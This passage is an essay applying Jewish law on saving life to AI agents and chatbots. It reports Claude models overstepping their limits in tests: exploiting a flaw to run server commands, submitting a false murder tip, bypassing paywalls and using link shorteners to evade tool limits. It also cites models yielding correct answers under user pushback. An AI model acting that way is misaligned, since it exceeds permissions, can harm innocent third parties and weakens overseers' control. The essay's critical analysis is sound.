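The praise for people who act without permission would be dangerous guidance for AI agents, which can fill in forms, run commands and navigate websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models taking unauthorized actions during tests and internal work. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits.

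In another incident, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model had been assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. It filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the killings. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

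Anthropic described the impact of the cases in its report as minimal, and this tip does not seem to have misled anyone. But a false tip that did reach a detective could waste time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Police reminded technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

Anthropic uses "persistence" for most of the behavior in its report, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. The rabbis' praise for the rescuer who breaks down the door without asking does not extend to a persistent agent, though the two may look alike. They praised speed because it could save the child behind the door, and the agent is only trying to finish a task.

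The rescuer can also act without asking a court because the rabbis have already told everyone that danger to life overrides the Sabbath. He is relying on a standing permission rather than his own authority, and it covers only what the rescue requires. Nobody had given Claude a standing permission to send tips to the police or get around a paywall.

The case is harder when an agent does have reason to think someone is dying. Suppose it controls the devices in an old man's home and detects that he has fallen and is not answering. Under the baraita, a neighbor should break in. The agent could unlock the door for an ambulance crew, but it could also let in a burglar who had imitated the sound of a fall. Its developer should decide beforehand whom it may call and when it may open the door, and test it for false alarms. Once the agent has that permission, it should not stop to ask again during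 the emergency. An agent without permission can still raise the alarm through the channels it has, but it should not break into other systems on its own judgment.

Developers have reason to be strict about what agents do on their own while agents still misjudge ordinary tasks. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Developers can keep such a restriction and still have a chatbot tell people to call an ambulance without hesitating, because the chatbot only gives advice and the person makes the call.

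### A user who would rather die than break the Sabbath

Suppose the father writes to the chatbot himself. He describes the pain and says he will not let anyone call an ambulance before nightfall, because he would rather die than have the Sabbath broken for him. Radbaz would have treated him by force. A chatbot can't do that, but it can explain the law to him, which is what the later authorities recommend doing first.

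The explanation has to be short. The chatbot could tell the user to call for help now, and add that Jewish law commands him to accept help and does not regard refusing it as piety. If he is still reading, the best addition is probably Duran's argument that the God who commanded him to keep the Sabbath also commanded him to break it to save life, because this appeals to his devotion. The chatbot should not call him a pious fool, since even Ovadia Yosef, who used the term, wanted the explanation to be tactful.

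Yosef also wanted influential rabbis to do the explaining, and a chatbot has no such standing. It should not pretend to be a rabbi or claim that the man's own rabbi has approved the call. It can give him the reference to Karo's ruling and urge him to tell whoever is in the house about the pain. Those people have their own duty to save him and may not share his scruple.

The father will probably argue. In *FaithfulBench*, models that knew the user's faith and began with a correct answer gave up at least part of it in about one in six conversations after the user pushed back. Simple insistence was the most effective kind of pushback. Those users generally wanted a more lenient answer than their religion allowed, whereas the father wants a stricter one, so the figure does not apply to him directly. Kadous and colleagues also noticed that models tend to treat the user's own choice as the highest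 good. Such a model might tell the father that it respects his decision, which he could take as approval.

The chatbot can acknowledge that the decision is his without agreeing that his religion supports it. It should keep advising him to call, and it can ask why he is refusing, but only after giving that advice. If he distrusts the hospital or fears an operation, an argument about the Sabbath will not help, and later authorities would give his reasons more weight. He can discuss those reasons with the ambulance crew.

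The chatbot should behave differently when there is more time. If a diabetic woman says two weeks before Yom Kippur that she intends to fast against her doctor's advice, "talk to your rabbi" is an excellent response. She is more likely to believe a rabbi than a machine, and the delay will not harm her. The chatbot could help her write down what the doctor said so that the rabbi has the facts.

This method works because the patient's own religion requires the treatment. A Jehovah's Witness's religion forbids blood transfusions, and a chatbot that told him otherwise would be wrong. If he refused one, it could still explain the medical danger and ask whether he would accept other treatments.

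If the son writes to the chatbot that his father has forbidden him to call an ambulance, it should tell him to call anyway. The call does not force treatment on anyone, and the father can still argue with the crew when they arrive.
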